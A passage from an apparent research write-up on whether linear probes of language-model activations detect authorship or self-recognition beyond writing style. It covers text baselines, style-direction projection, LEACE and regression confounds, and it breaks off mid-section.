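Word n-grams are runs of neighboring words, usually one or two words long. Character n-grams are runs of a few letters, spaces or punctuation marks. An n-gram classifier counts the runs in each text, usually gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF), and learns which ones go with which author. A classifier on surface statistics uses a much shorter list of numbers. Laubrock used 14, including text length, average word and sentence length, amount of punctuation, and the number of different words divided by the total. The code study's rule of always choosing the longer solution is a surface baseline with a single feature.

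A token's input embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so a probe on the average of a text's embeddings can use which tokens the text contains but not their order. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. If a probe on a middle layer does no better than this one, there is no evidence that the layers in between helped with the task.

For a text of N tokens, the formula for perplexity is

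perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The researcher should compute perplexity with the same context that the probe has, because adding or removing the prompt can change the result completely. The result also depends on whether low or high perplexity is treated as the sign of a model's own text. Ardoin and colleagues expected models' own summaries to have lower perplexity than human ones, so Ministral's result of 32 without the prompt looks like a failure. But a classifier that had learned the direction from training texts would have reversed the scores and reached about 68.

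A linear probe can fit almost any labeling of its training texts, because an activation often has thousands of numbers while a corpus may have only a few hundred texts. To test the procedure, the researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat every step. Performance on held-out texts should then fall to chance. If it stays higher, something is inflating the scores, such as reporting the best of 32 layers after looking at the test results.

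| Baseline | A probe that clearly beats it must use more than |
|---|---|
| Surface statistics | length, punctuation and similar counts |
| Word n-grams | vocabulary and short phrases |
| Character n-grams | spelling, word endings and punctuation habits |
| Input embeddings | the mix of tokens, whatever their order |
| Perplexity | how predictable the text is to the model |
| Shuffled labels | accidental patterns in the training texts |

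Shuffling the labels removes their correlation with both style and authorship, so a probe that uses only style will pass this check.

### Matching a baseline and beating it

A probe that only matches the accuracy of the best text baseline gives no evidence that the activations hold anything about the author beyond style, though the probe might still be using different cues. Suppose a probe and an n-gram classifier each get 85 of 100 texts right. If they get the same 15 wrong, the probe probably adds nothing. If their errors fall on different texts, a classifier that combines both scores should do better than either, which the researcher can check on held-out texts.

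When a probe beats the baselines on text that has no record of its origin, it must be using something in the text that they miss. Laubrock gives an example from outside authorship, a public collection of Chicago hotel reviews, half written by guests and half by people who had never stayed at the hotels. Probes separated the genuine reviews from the fakes with a d-prime of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 2.44 for a word-frequency classifier. The models presumably had no other way of knowing who had stayed at the hotels, so the wording evidently has clues that word counts don't fully capture.

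The comparison is informative only if the baselines are strong. A probe can easily beat a rule based on text length, and may just as easily beat perplexity computed without the prompt. The probe also has an unfair advantage if the researcher tries every layer and reports the best result. To avoid this, the researcher should either run a similar search for the n-gram classifier or choose the layer using a separate set of texts.

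### German texts written to match a human style

Laubrock ran nearly all of these baselines on texts whose makers had tried to remove obvious AI style. For the chats, psychology students wrote short messages on current topics. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote messages on the same topics in up to three steps. The basic prompt asked for a natural, spontaneous message in a private group chat. A second prompt added the same student's other messages as a guide to tone, sentence length and punctuation. Finally, the models revised these messages using students' written comments on what still sounded like AI. Laubrock cut all messages to their first 25 words and discarded shorter ones, which left 61 human and 239 AI messages.

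The newspaper corpus was built in a similar way. A Gemma model extracted the facts from each human article and wrote a profile of the journalist's style based on the journalist's other articles. GPT-5.4 wrote an article of the same length from the facts, with or without the profile. It then revised the style-matched versions to avoid nine habits that students had identified as typical of AI, such as dashes and lists of exactly three items. The corpus has 103 segments from 14 articles. The third corpus pairs human and ChatGPT summaries of 119 textbook chapters.

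The probes took as input the activation at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. All texts derived from one human original stayed on the same side of each training-test split. With labels shuffled within these groups, the average AUC was 0.50, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the scores.

On the chats, the word n-gram classifier gave the AI message the higher score in about 89 percent of human-AI pairs, compared with 83 percent for the median probe and 85 percent for the probe on input embeddings. The n-gram classifier did just as well when Laubrock held out all of a student's messages instead of single messages, so it wasn't relying on the habits of particular students. On the other two corpora it was nearly perfect, which left the probes almost no room to do better.

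The style matching therefore left much of the AI style in place. The chat corpus includes messages from the basic prompt, so its score doesn't isolate the revised ones, but telling a model to imitate a human is clearly a poor substitute for measuring the result. Detectors also differed in how much of the remaining style they picked up. EditLens, which other researchers had trained on English text, had an AUC of 0.99 on the textbook summaries, 0.73 on the news and only 0.57 on the chats, so using it alone would have made the chats seem almost free of AI style.

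The probes might outperform the n-gram classifier when they use activations from the text itself instead of the last token of the prompt. Their d-prime on the chats then ranged from 1.30 to 2.48 across models and layers, and the top of this range is well above the classifier's 1.73. But the highest of so many results will be partly luck, and Laubrock doesn't present it as an advantage over the baselines. A fair test would fix the layer in advance and compare the two methods on the same messages.

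These results concern the contrast between human and AI text, not between self and other. Laubrock makes the same distinction and suggests that post-training may improve a model's recognition of its own text while making it worse at judging AI text in general. The study is still directly relevant to self-recognition research that compares a model's own text with human text, since the same lexical cues are available there.

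### A direction that changes sign

Held-out texts from the same corpus share its quirks, so a good score on them can't show that a direction means the same thing elsewhere. Testing the probe unchanged on another kind of text is more demanding. If w is the probe's direction and δ is the average AI activation minus the average human activation in the new corpus, then roughly

d′ = (w · δ) / (spread of the scores within each class)

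A single authorship direction would make w · δ clearly positive in every corpus. If w picked up only the quirks of one corpus, w · δ could take any value elsewhere, and a negative value would mean that the cues for one authorship class had become cues for the other.

The two classes switched sides when Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats. In the Gemma models, the reversal was about as large on the text itself as at the last token of the prompt. The classes also reversed in Qwen3, with d-primes of −0.48 and −0.60. The probe directions for the two corpora had a cosine of about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

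The relationship between formality and authorship, for example, can reverse from one kind of text to another. By a measure based on long words and capitalized nouns, the AI texts were less formal than the human ones in the chats and the news, but more formal in the textbook summaries. A probe that learned from the chats to treat informality as a sign of AI authorship would make errors on the textbook summaries.

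The reversal seems to come from the texts themselves. In a later experiment, Laubrock trained word and character n-gram classifiers on a different set of news articles and applied them to the chats. Their d-primes were −0.53 and −0.55, compared with −0.44 for a probe trained on the same articles. The n-gram classifiers used no activations, so the change of sign can be explained without anything specific to language models.

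The reversal is strong evidence against a single direction that works across genres, but a weaker shared component could still exist. A probe relies most on the features that best separate its training texts, so strong cues specific to one genre can mask a weak general one. Probes trained on the chats did transfer to other texts with the correct sign, though weakly (median d-primes between 0.37 and 0.87). Training on several genres and testing on one left out would be a better test for a shared component. The newspaper corpus also has only 14 source articles, and one probe trained on it, in the base version of OLMo 2, did not reliably separate the chats in either direction.

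The same test would be useful for claims about self-recognition. Ardoin and colleagues tested only whether their classifier carried over from one BBC news subject to another, where most of the style stays the same. Testing whether it carries over from news summaries to chat messages would be far more informative.

### What the models' answers follow

Probes unsurprisingly do better than asking a model directly, because a probe learns from labeled examples, while a model answering a question relies on whatever it already associates with AI text. Laubrock asked each model in German whether a human or an AI had written the text, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In 23 of 36 combinations of model version and corpus, the same answer was more probable for more than 95 percent of the texts. How much more probable it was still varied from text to text, so the probabilities could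 be used to rank the texts.

In the models' answers, human texts often ranked as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts did. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's answers had a d-prime of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, although every model's probe reached at least 1.65 there. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it would affect human and AI texts alike and leave their order unchanged. Laubrock compared each post-trained model with its base version on the same prompt and found that post-training lowered the d-prime of the answers by 0.34 on average.

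Showing the models 16 labeled examples before each message improved their ranking of the chats in 8 of 11 cases. Their errors evidently came partly from incorrect assumptions about what AI text looks like, which correct examples could change.

Laubrock then changed that idea by training the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled as human or AI. Its d-prime on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 for a model trained with random labels. On the chats, its d-prime fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21 for the random-label model. The model had learned the cues for news and applied them to the chats, where they were misleading.

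This experiment also includes a probe that beats its baselines. Laubrock trained a probe on news using the activations of the original base model, and applied it to the 300 chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with only 0.32 and 0.43 for word and character n-gram classifiers trained on the same news. The probe's correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for the word n-gram scores and 0.59 after controlling for the character n-gram scores. For the model trained with random labels, the probe's correlation was 0.04.

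So the activations contained information about the news texts that n-grams did not capture, and the fine-tuned model's answers came to follow it. This is better evidence than a high probe score alone because it connects the probe to the model's behavior on individual texts and controls for simple wording. But the model was still following cues for AI-written news, and those cues led to wrong answers on the chats.

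### Self-recognition claims without a word-count baseline

Ardoin and colleagues tried to control length and formatting with a prompt that asked for a neutral journalistic tone and a given range of words, and forbade lists and introductory remarks. Human summaries still averaged 25.7 tokens, compared with 27.1 for Llama-3.2-1B, about 31 for the two larger Llama models, and 44.0 for Ministral. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, the reported averages and spreads imply that length alone would separate Ministral's summaries from the human ones with an AUC of about 0.91, but Llama-3.2-1B's with only about 0.55. Yet the classifier for Llama-3.2-1B scored 98.6 out of 100 without the prompt, so length can't have been its main cue.

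A stricter control supports this. The researchers lowercased all summaries, removed the punctuation, and kept only the 10% of human-model pairs closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every news category.

Length, capitals and punctuation therefore explain very little of the result. Word choice could still explain most of it, and Ardoin and colleagues think the classifier relies mainly on style. Their baseline was perplexity, which reduces a text to one number and can miss a preference for particular words. Perplexity is a sensible baseline for self-recognition, since they note that in earlier work Llama 3 did not consistently recognize its own text better than perplexity-based rules did. But a word n-gram classifier on the same summaries would be more revealing here, and it takes very little compute.

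Ardoin and colleagues also tested how well each classifier told the other models' summaries from human ones. The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations was 98.0 percent accurate when Llama-3.1-8B had written the machine summaries and 98.65 percent accurate when Ministral had. A detector of Llama-3.1-8B's own writing should have rejected Ministral's summaries, so this classifier is better described as a detector of machine summaries. The classifier trained on Ministral was only 77 to 81 percent accurate on summaries by the Llama models. That may reflect something specific to Ministral, but a classifier trained on Ministral's long summaries could also have trouble with shorter ones.

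Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *Cognitive Surgery*, an earlier version of *From Implicit to Explicit*. They argue that models have an "implicit territorial awareness", meaning that they distinguish their own texts internally but don't use this ability in their answers. When asked about one text at a time, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model were right 39 to 49 percent of the time on average. Their activations separated the authors much better than their answers did.

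Their method takes the final-layer activation at the last token and finds the 64 main directions for the model's own texts and another 64 for the other author's. It assigns a new text to whichever set captures more of its activation. In symbols, with V for a matrix of 64 directions and h for the activation, it compares

E_self = ‖V_selfᵀ h‖ and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀ h‖

The intervention then pushes the activation towards the output for the corresponding answer. With it, average accuracy rose to 83.3 percent for Qwen, 66.2 percent for Llama and 88.0 percent for DeepSeek.

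The intervention makes the model output the classifier's verdict, so the improved answers measure how good the classifier is. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with the models' unaided answers and with two variants that also used activations, but not with a classifier that sees only the text. This omission matters because *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* showed that ordinary text classifiers are very good at telling assistants apart. A classifier based on word counts might well match Qwen's near-perfect score against human text. Qwen's scores against some other assistants are much lower, so a text classifier has a lot of room to do better there.

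They also found that the main directions for different authors were far apart. But 64 directions estimated from a few hundred texts, in a space with thousands of dimensions, will be partly noise, so even two random halves of Qwen's own texts would give different directions. The distance between authors needs to exceed the distance between those halves, a comparison that is another form of the shuffled-label check.

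Another of their observations is more promising. When the prompt asked Qwen whether it had written the text, its own texts stood out more clearly from the others, while human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart. The texts were the same with and without the question, so a text-only baseline could not change in this way. But the evidence is a set of two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which can distort the distances between groups. Measuring the same probe's AUC with and without the question would test the idea more reliably.

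### Style at every layer

Deeper layers may still represent style rather than something more abstract about the author. The clearest evidence on this comes from research on human writing. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied networks that judge whether two passages of scholarly prose have the same authors. These networks are encoders, which turn a passage into vectors and don't generate text. Three of them started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, but differed mainly in how they compared passages. One averaged its vectors before comparing them. The other two compared single tokens or pairs of tokens, and returned about four times as many of the right passages in their top 20 results as the first did.

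The researchers trained linear probes on 10,000 passages to predict measurable features of style from the average activation at each of 23 layers, and tested them on another 2,000. They scored the probes by R², the share of a feature's variation that the probe predicts. At each layer, the scores were nearly the same in all three networks and in E5, an off-the-shelf encoder built for search that had never been trained on authorship.

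| Feature of style | Best R², three authorship networks | Best R², E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.575 to 0.580 | 0.576 |
| Frequency of "we" | 0.499 to 0.505 | 0.493 |
| Frequency of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Frequency of periods | 0.468 to 0.502 | 0.479 |
| Frequency of colons | 0.473 | 0.463 |

A model's activations can evidently contain authors' style even if the model has learned nothing about the authors. The values are also well below 1. A program can compute average word length exactly, while these probes recovered less than 60 percent of its variation. This gap may help explain how a simple classifier on the text can outperform a probe.

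The networks differed much more in where they used the information. Kulumba and colleagues ran a network on a passage by the wrong author, replaced the activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and checked whether the network now ranked the passages correctly. The averaging network passed 75 percent correct at layer 10, and the other two at layers 15 and 16. The style probes did not reveal this difference, so a feature can be equally readable in two networks that use it at different depths and with very different success.

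These are small encoders reading human academic prose, so the exact layers won't carry over to large chat models. But the classifiers of Ardoin and colleagues show a similarly flat pattern in generative models. Without the prompt, the three Llama classifiers lost only 1.4 to 1.8 points when they used the first layer instead of the best one. The model has done very little processing by the first layer, so most of what separated its summaries from the BBC's must have been close to the surface of the text.

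## Estimating a style direction and projecting it out

Text baselines show how much of a probe's score style could explain, but not how well the probe would do without style. To test that, a researcher can remove style from the activations by projecting out a style direction, then check whether a new probe still tells the authors apart. Ackerman and Panickssery projected out nuisance directions in a similar way in their work on Llama 3.

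The method has four steps:

1. Take texts in which the same author writes in two styles, and average the activations for each style. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the style direction.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along that direction.
3. Train a new authorship probe on the projected activations.
4. Test the new probe on texts from held-out sources, meaning prompts or source documents that contributed nothing to the style direction or to the probe's training.

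### Why the author has to stay constant

Suppose that formatting a text shifts its average activation by f, and that having the model under study write it, instead of the other author, shifts the average by a. Let p be the share of formatted texts that the model wrote, and q the share of plain texts that it wrote. The two ways of computing a style difference then give:

- one author's formatted texts minus the same author's plain texts: f
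- all formatted texts minus all plain texts: f + (p − q)a

In the earlier table, where the model wrote 80 of the 100 formatted texts and 20 of the 100 plain ones, the pooled difference is f + 0.6a. Projecting it out removes part of the authorship signal along with the formatting. This lowers the probe's score, which looks like evidence that the probe relied on style.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in the vectors that an image model computes for 19,237 chest X-rays. The label of interest was a collapsed lung, which corresponds to authorship here, and the attribute to remove was a chest tube, which corresponds to style. The two were strongly associated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without one.

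A linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.907 on the original vectors. The AUC fell to 0.731 when the researchers estimated the tube's effect from the whole collection and removed it, but only to 0.865 when they estimated the effect separately for each diagnosis and removed both directions. Much of the larger drop therefore came from how they estimated the effect. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the advantage of separate estimates was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests. A balanced crossed design should also avoid most of the problem, because it leaves author and style unassociated.

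He and colleagues also proved that if author and style are correlated, no edit can hide style from linear classifiers both in the whole collection and within each author's texts while leaving a linear authorship signal. This is because knowing the author helps in guessing the style. A style probe trained on everyone's texts may therefore still beat chance after a successful removal, so the researcher should check for leftover style within each author's texts separately.

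Ideally, the same author answers the same prompt in both styles, so that subtracting one text's representation from the other's largely cancels the topic. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, built a large collection that comes close to this. Three open models (Phi-4, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B) answered 300,000 real questions, each under two different style instructions. Each instruction combines up to ten of 1,010 style features, such as "use short, punchy words", so a researcher studying one feature would have to select suitable answers.

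Estimating the style direction accurately takes more texts than one might expect. If activations have 4,096 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a style, and the true difference between the two styles' averages has length 3, then with 200 texts per style the random error in the estimated difference has a length of about 6.4. The estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.42 with the true one, and projecting it out leaves about 90 percent of the true difference. With 10,000 texts per style, the cosine is 0.96 and about 29 percent remains.

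Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so these figures are only a guide. A quick way to check the estimated direction is to compute it twice, from two random halves of the texts, and compare the results. In the example with 200 texts per style, the two estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

### Subtracting the direction and retraining the probe

For an activation h and a style direction s of length one, the projected activation is

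h′ = h − (h·s)s

The product h·s is the activation's score along s. Take h = (3, 1) and s = (0.6, 0.8):

h·s = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The projected activation scores 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0 along s, as it should.

In the toy model with six texts, the authorship probe was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that is also the style direction. After the projection, all six texts score 0 along it, so the old probe does no better than chance. A new probe can still use the one remaining direction, (0.8, −0.6). Along it, the model's own texts score 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the others score 0.8, −1.2 and 1.4. The model's own text scores higher in five of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.56. This is only slightly above chance, but a real activation has thousands of remaining directions that might also separate the authors.

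Testing only a probe trained before the projection can make a signal seem to vanish when it is still there. Applying this old probe, with weights w, to projected activations is the same as applying the weights w − (w·s)s to the original ones. The probe learned w when it could still use the style direction s, and different weights may work much better without s. The old probe's threshold may also be wrong. If nearly all activations had positive scores along s, removing that component shifts nearly all of the probe's outputs in the same direction, and its accuracy can fall to 50 percent even if it still ranks the texts correctly.

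In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested how well a retrained classifier could recover gender from word embeddings after gender directions were removed. They started with vectors for words that lean male or female, which a linear classifier could separate perfectly. After they removed ten directions that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", a newly trained linear classifier was still 80.7 percent accurate.

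### What linear removal guarantees

Projecting out the difference of means does come with a guarantee. Write δ for the difference between the two styles' average activations, so that s is δ divided by its length. After the projection, the difference between the averages is

δ − (δ·s)s = 0

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the two classes have different average activations. Equal averages rule this out because the usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on that class's average activation. If both classes have the same average, the classifier can do no better than give every text the same prediction.

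"Beating a constant guess" here means achieving a lower training loss. A linear rule that fails to do this can still do well on other measures, such as accuracy. Suppose nine of ten formatted texts score −1 along some direction and the tenth scores 9, while ten plain texts all score 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would give this direction no weight. But a rule that calls every text below −0.5 formatted would classify 19 of the 20 correctly. Such distributions are probably uncommon in activations, but a quick plot of the scores would reveal them.

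Projecting out a trained style classifier's weight vector, instead of the difference of means, does not generally make the averages equal. If the averages differ by (2, 1) and the classifier's direction is (1, 0), the projection leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a new classifier can use. The two directions differ because the classifier's direction also depends on how the activations vary within each class. A support vector machine's direction, for example, depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes.

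Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the step in a method they call iterative nullspace projection. They train a classifier, project out its weights, train another on the result, and continue until no new classifier does better than guessing. On the word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent. For correlated labels, they also suggest training each round's classifier on examples from a single class of the main task. In an authorship study, this would mean training each style classifier on one author's texts.

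Each round of the iterative method deletes another direction, along with whatever else the model stores there. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same gender task in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). A single projection along the difference of means did what took the iterative method 10 to 15 rounds, and it changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

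Neither method guarantees anything about nonlinear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. A study of face photographs by He and colleagues found something similar. After linear removal, a small neural network scored an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 for the removed attribute, while a linear probe scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, depending on the image model. The linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the removal, but the mathematics guarantees that score, so it is no evidence of success. If the authorship probe is itself nonlinear, it may still use style after a perfect linear removal.

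### Making the smallest change

Many different edits make the averages equal. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the style difference there, and then reverses the rescaling. For two styles this comes to

h′ = h − δ · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

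Here μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. The formula measures style along one direction, w, and subtracts it along another, δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to the simple projection when the activations average zero and their numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance.

LEACE can remove style while changing the activation less than the simple projection does. Suppose an activation has two numbers, t and t + z, where t depends on the topic and z on the style, and each is 1 or −1 at random. The styles' averages differ only in the second number. The simple projection sets that number to zero, which also deletes its copy of the topic. Because the first number equals t, LEACE can use it to subtract only z from the second, leaving (t, t). The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for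 the simple projection.

The difference matters when a researcher feeds the edited activations back into the model. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that ignores correlations between an activation's numbers. For two classes, that cruder method is the same as the simple projection. Both methods satisfy the linear guarantee, so most of the damage from the cruder one was unrelated to parts of speech.

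The choice matters much less for a retrained linear probe. In the example, a probe can compute the same linear scores from (t, 0) as from (t, t). This is true in general, because both edits destroy only the direction δ. The results can still differ if the probe's training penalizes large weights, as it usually does when activations have thousands of numbers.

The choice between LEACE and the iterative method can change a study's conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that removed part-of-speech information from BERT, a small language model, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. Even after the twenty rounds, a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The iterative method damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, and LEACE did so at layer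 11, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about where the model depends on the information.

### Regressing out measured features

Some aspects of style, such as length, don't divide naturally into two classes. A researcher can measure them with a program and use regression to remove their effects from the activations. For each number h_j in the activation, the regression fits

h_j = b_j0 + b_j1 f_1 + … + b_jk f_k + e_j

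where f_1 to f_k are the measured features of the text. The authorship probe then sees only the residuals e_j. To hold the author constant, the researcher can include the author as an extra term when fitting the coefficients, but subtract only the part due to style.

This technique is common in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on scans and worry about confounds such as head size. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain responds to the names of familiar people and places, treats the length of each name as a confound. For each data split, the researchers fitted the regression on the training set alone, then applied its coefficients to both the training and test sets.

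Fitting the regression once on all the data can seriously distort the result. If style and author coincide almost perfectly, equalizing the style averages over all the texts also brings the overall difference between the authors close to zero. When 80 percent of the texts are then put in the training set, any chance difference between the authors in that set must be balanced by an opposite difference in the test set. The opposite difference must be four times as large because the test set is a quarter of the size. A probe that learns the training difference will rank the test texts backwards.

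Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this bias in both real and simulated data. Fitting the regression on the whole dataset made classifiers perform too poorly, sometimes well below chance, and fitting it within each cross-validation fold removed the bias. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares the two procedures for predicting people's sex from brain scans and also favors fitting within folds, which gave estimates closer to performance on new data. The same rule should apply to style directions and to LEACE, since both are estimated from data.

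Another weakness of regression is that it can add style information to the activation. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.4 in plain texts and 0.6 in formatted ones. Regression subtracts these averages, which leaves −0.4 or 0.6 for plain texts and −0.6 or 0.4 for formatted ones. A linear probe can no longer learn style from this number, but a nonlinear one can now identify the style of every text, which it could not do before. Projection can't add information because it uses only the activation itself.

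Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage*. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a likely case, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of people's test scores. The risk is greatest when the confounds are strongly related to the label and the data have many features, both of which are typical of authorship probes. In He and colleagues' X-rays, a regression of this kind helped a neural network detect the chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14. Regressing out measured features is therefore safest with a linear probe. Researchers can also use the features to define style classes, such as long and short texts, and apply a projection instead.

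### Why one direction is rarely enough

A contrast between formatted and plain text doesn't capture tone or word choice. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) found that different aspects of style only partly share a direction. Removing a single direction is therefore unlikely to remove every aspect of style.

The researchers took samples of people's writing and had a language model rewrite each one to reverse one aspect of its style, such as tone, syntax or structure. For each aspect, they subtracted the average activation of the rewrites from that of the original to get a direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, every pair of aspect directions had a strongly positive cosine, averaged over 15 writing samples. After the researchers removed the main component the directions shared, 60 percent of the pairs had negative cosines. The remaining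 part of each direction averaged 63 percent of the original length, so projecting out only the shared component would leave most of each direction in place.

The remainders also affected style when the researchers used them for steering, adding a direction to the activations while the model wrote. The shared component alone produced text that scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the target style. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and adding them with the opposite sign lowered it to 0.153.

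A researcher should therefore remove a subspace spanned by several style directions. Subtracting each direction separately doesn't work if they overlap. Take h = (3, 1) again, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Together they span the whole plane, so nothing should remain. But subtracting 3 × (1, 0) and 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (−1.56, −1.08), because the overlapping part went twice. The solution is to convert the directions into perpendicular ones of length one, q_1 to q_k, that span the same subspace, and then compute

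h′ = h − (h·q_1)q_1 − … − (h·q_k)q_k

LEACE does the equivalent automatically when it receives several style labels.

It is harder to say what the projection has removed. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 200 rewrites per aspect for how much each aspect had changed. The intended aspect changed the most in 98.5 percent of the vocabulary rewrites but in only 25.5 percent of the structure rewrites. A "structure" direction estimated from such texts therefore mixes structure with other things. This does little harm if those are only other aspects of style, but a lot if they include authorship.

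### When the style vector contains authorship

The shared component may be an example of this. Tran and colleagues needed 16 generated texts per writing sample, four rewrites for each of four aspects, so each contrast evidently compared rewrites with the person's own text. Every direction was then a human text minus machine-written ones, and the difference between human and machine writing would appear in all of them. The researchers warn that the shared component could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites.

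The same problem is easier to see in StyleVector, a method for making a model write like a particular person. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took texts a person had written, such as headlines for articles, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each from the same input. They subtracted the activations for GPT-3.5's versions from those for the person's texts, and called the average difference the person's style vector. The idea is that both versions have the same content but only the person's has a personal style.

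GPT-3.5 has a style of its own, however. In the earlier notation, human text has the average activation m, the assistant register adds r, and a particular assistant adds o. If u is the shift due to one person's habits, the style vector is

(m + u) − (m + r + o) = u − r − o

So the vector contains the person's habits, but also the whole difference between human and assistant writing, with its sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues support their reading of the vector with a probe that separates each person's texts from GPT-3.5's with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer, but a probe that only detected machine writing could do the same.

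This isn't a problem for using StyleVector to personalize text, since sounding less like an assistant is part of sounding like a particular person. One person's vector did match real habits, such as headlines with a colon followed by "Tips for". But if a researcher used such a vector as the style direction in a study comparing a model's text with human text, projecting it out would remove much of the contrast the probe was trained to detect. The probe's failure would then seem to prove that it had only detected style.

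Comparing the vectors of different people can reveal the problem. Vectors that capture personal habits should point in many directions, so if they all point roughly the same way, they probably share the human-machine difference. A better contrast compares one person's texts with other people's texts on the same task, which leaves out r and o.

### Checks on the projection

Three checks help to show that a projection removed style and little else:

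| Check | Result if the projection worked |
|---|---|
| Remove the same number of random directions instead | The authorship score stays about the same |
| Train a new style probe within each author's texts and test it on held-out sources | The style probe scores at chance |
| Train a new probe for something unrelated, such as topic | The probe scores about as well as before |

Projecting out random directions shows how much of an effect comes from removing dimensions of any kind. Using iterative projection to remove gender from word embeddings had seemed to improve them, raising their correlation with human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their single targeted one, so the gain didn't come from removing gender.

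Random directions are a lenient control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of the variance on average, while a style direction may account for much more. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting random directions left LLaMA 7B's loss at 0.69 bits per byte. A stricter control is to shuffle the style labels within each author's texts, estimate a direction from the shuffled labels, and project that out. This direction tends to lie where the activations vary most, so removing it is more likely to do damage than removing a random one.

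If the style probe still beats chance, the researcher needs to use more texts to estimate the style directions or project out more directions. It is also worth running a nonlinear style probe and a probe for a style feature left out of the projection. For example, if a probe can still easily predict sentence length after tone and formatting are removed, an authorship probe could be using sentence length too.

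The accuracy of the unrelated topic probe limits how many directions to remove. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds of iterative projection on a similar task, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. If the topic probe loses as much accuracy as the authorship probe, the projection has damaged the activations generally, and the authorship result can't be attributed to style.

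## Interpreting an authorship signal that survives or disappears

After a projection, a newly trained authorship probe may still tell the authors apart, or it may fall to chance. Both results have several possible explanations:

| Result | Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal survives | The texts carry an authorship signal separate from style | The probe also works on styles absent from its training |
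| Signal survives | The projection missed some aspects of style | The probe keeps getting worse as more style directions go |
| Signal survives | Nonlinear traces of the removed style remain | A nonlinear probe can still predict the style |
| Signal disappears | The signal was style | A planted signal gets through the same procedure |
| Signal disappears | The style direction contained authorship | A planted signal disappears too |
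| Signal disappears | The signal remains in a nonlinear form | A nonlinear authorship probe still works |

If a text has no record of its origin, any authorship signal, even one separate from style, must come from the wording. For example, the signal might reflect how probable the text is under the model's own weights.

### Why a mostly shared signal still looks strong

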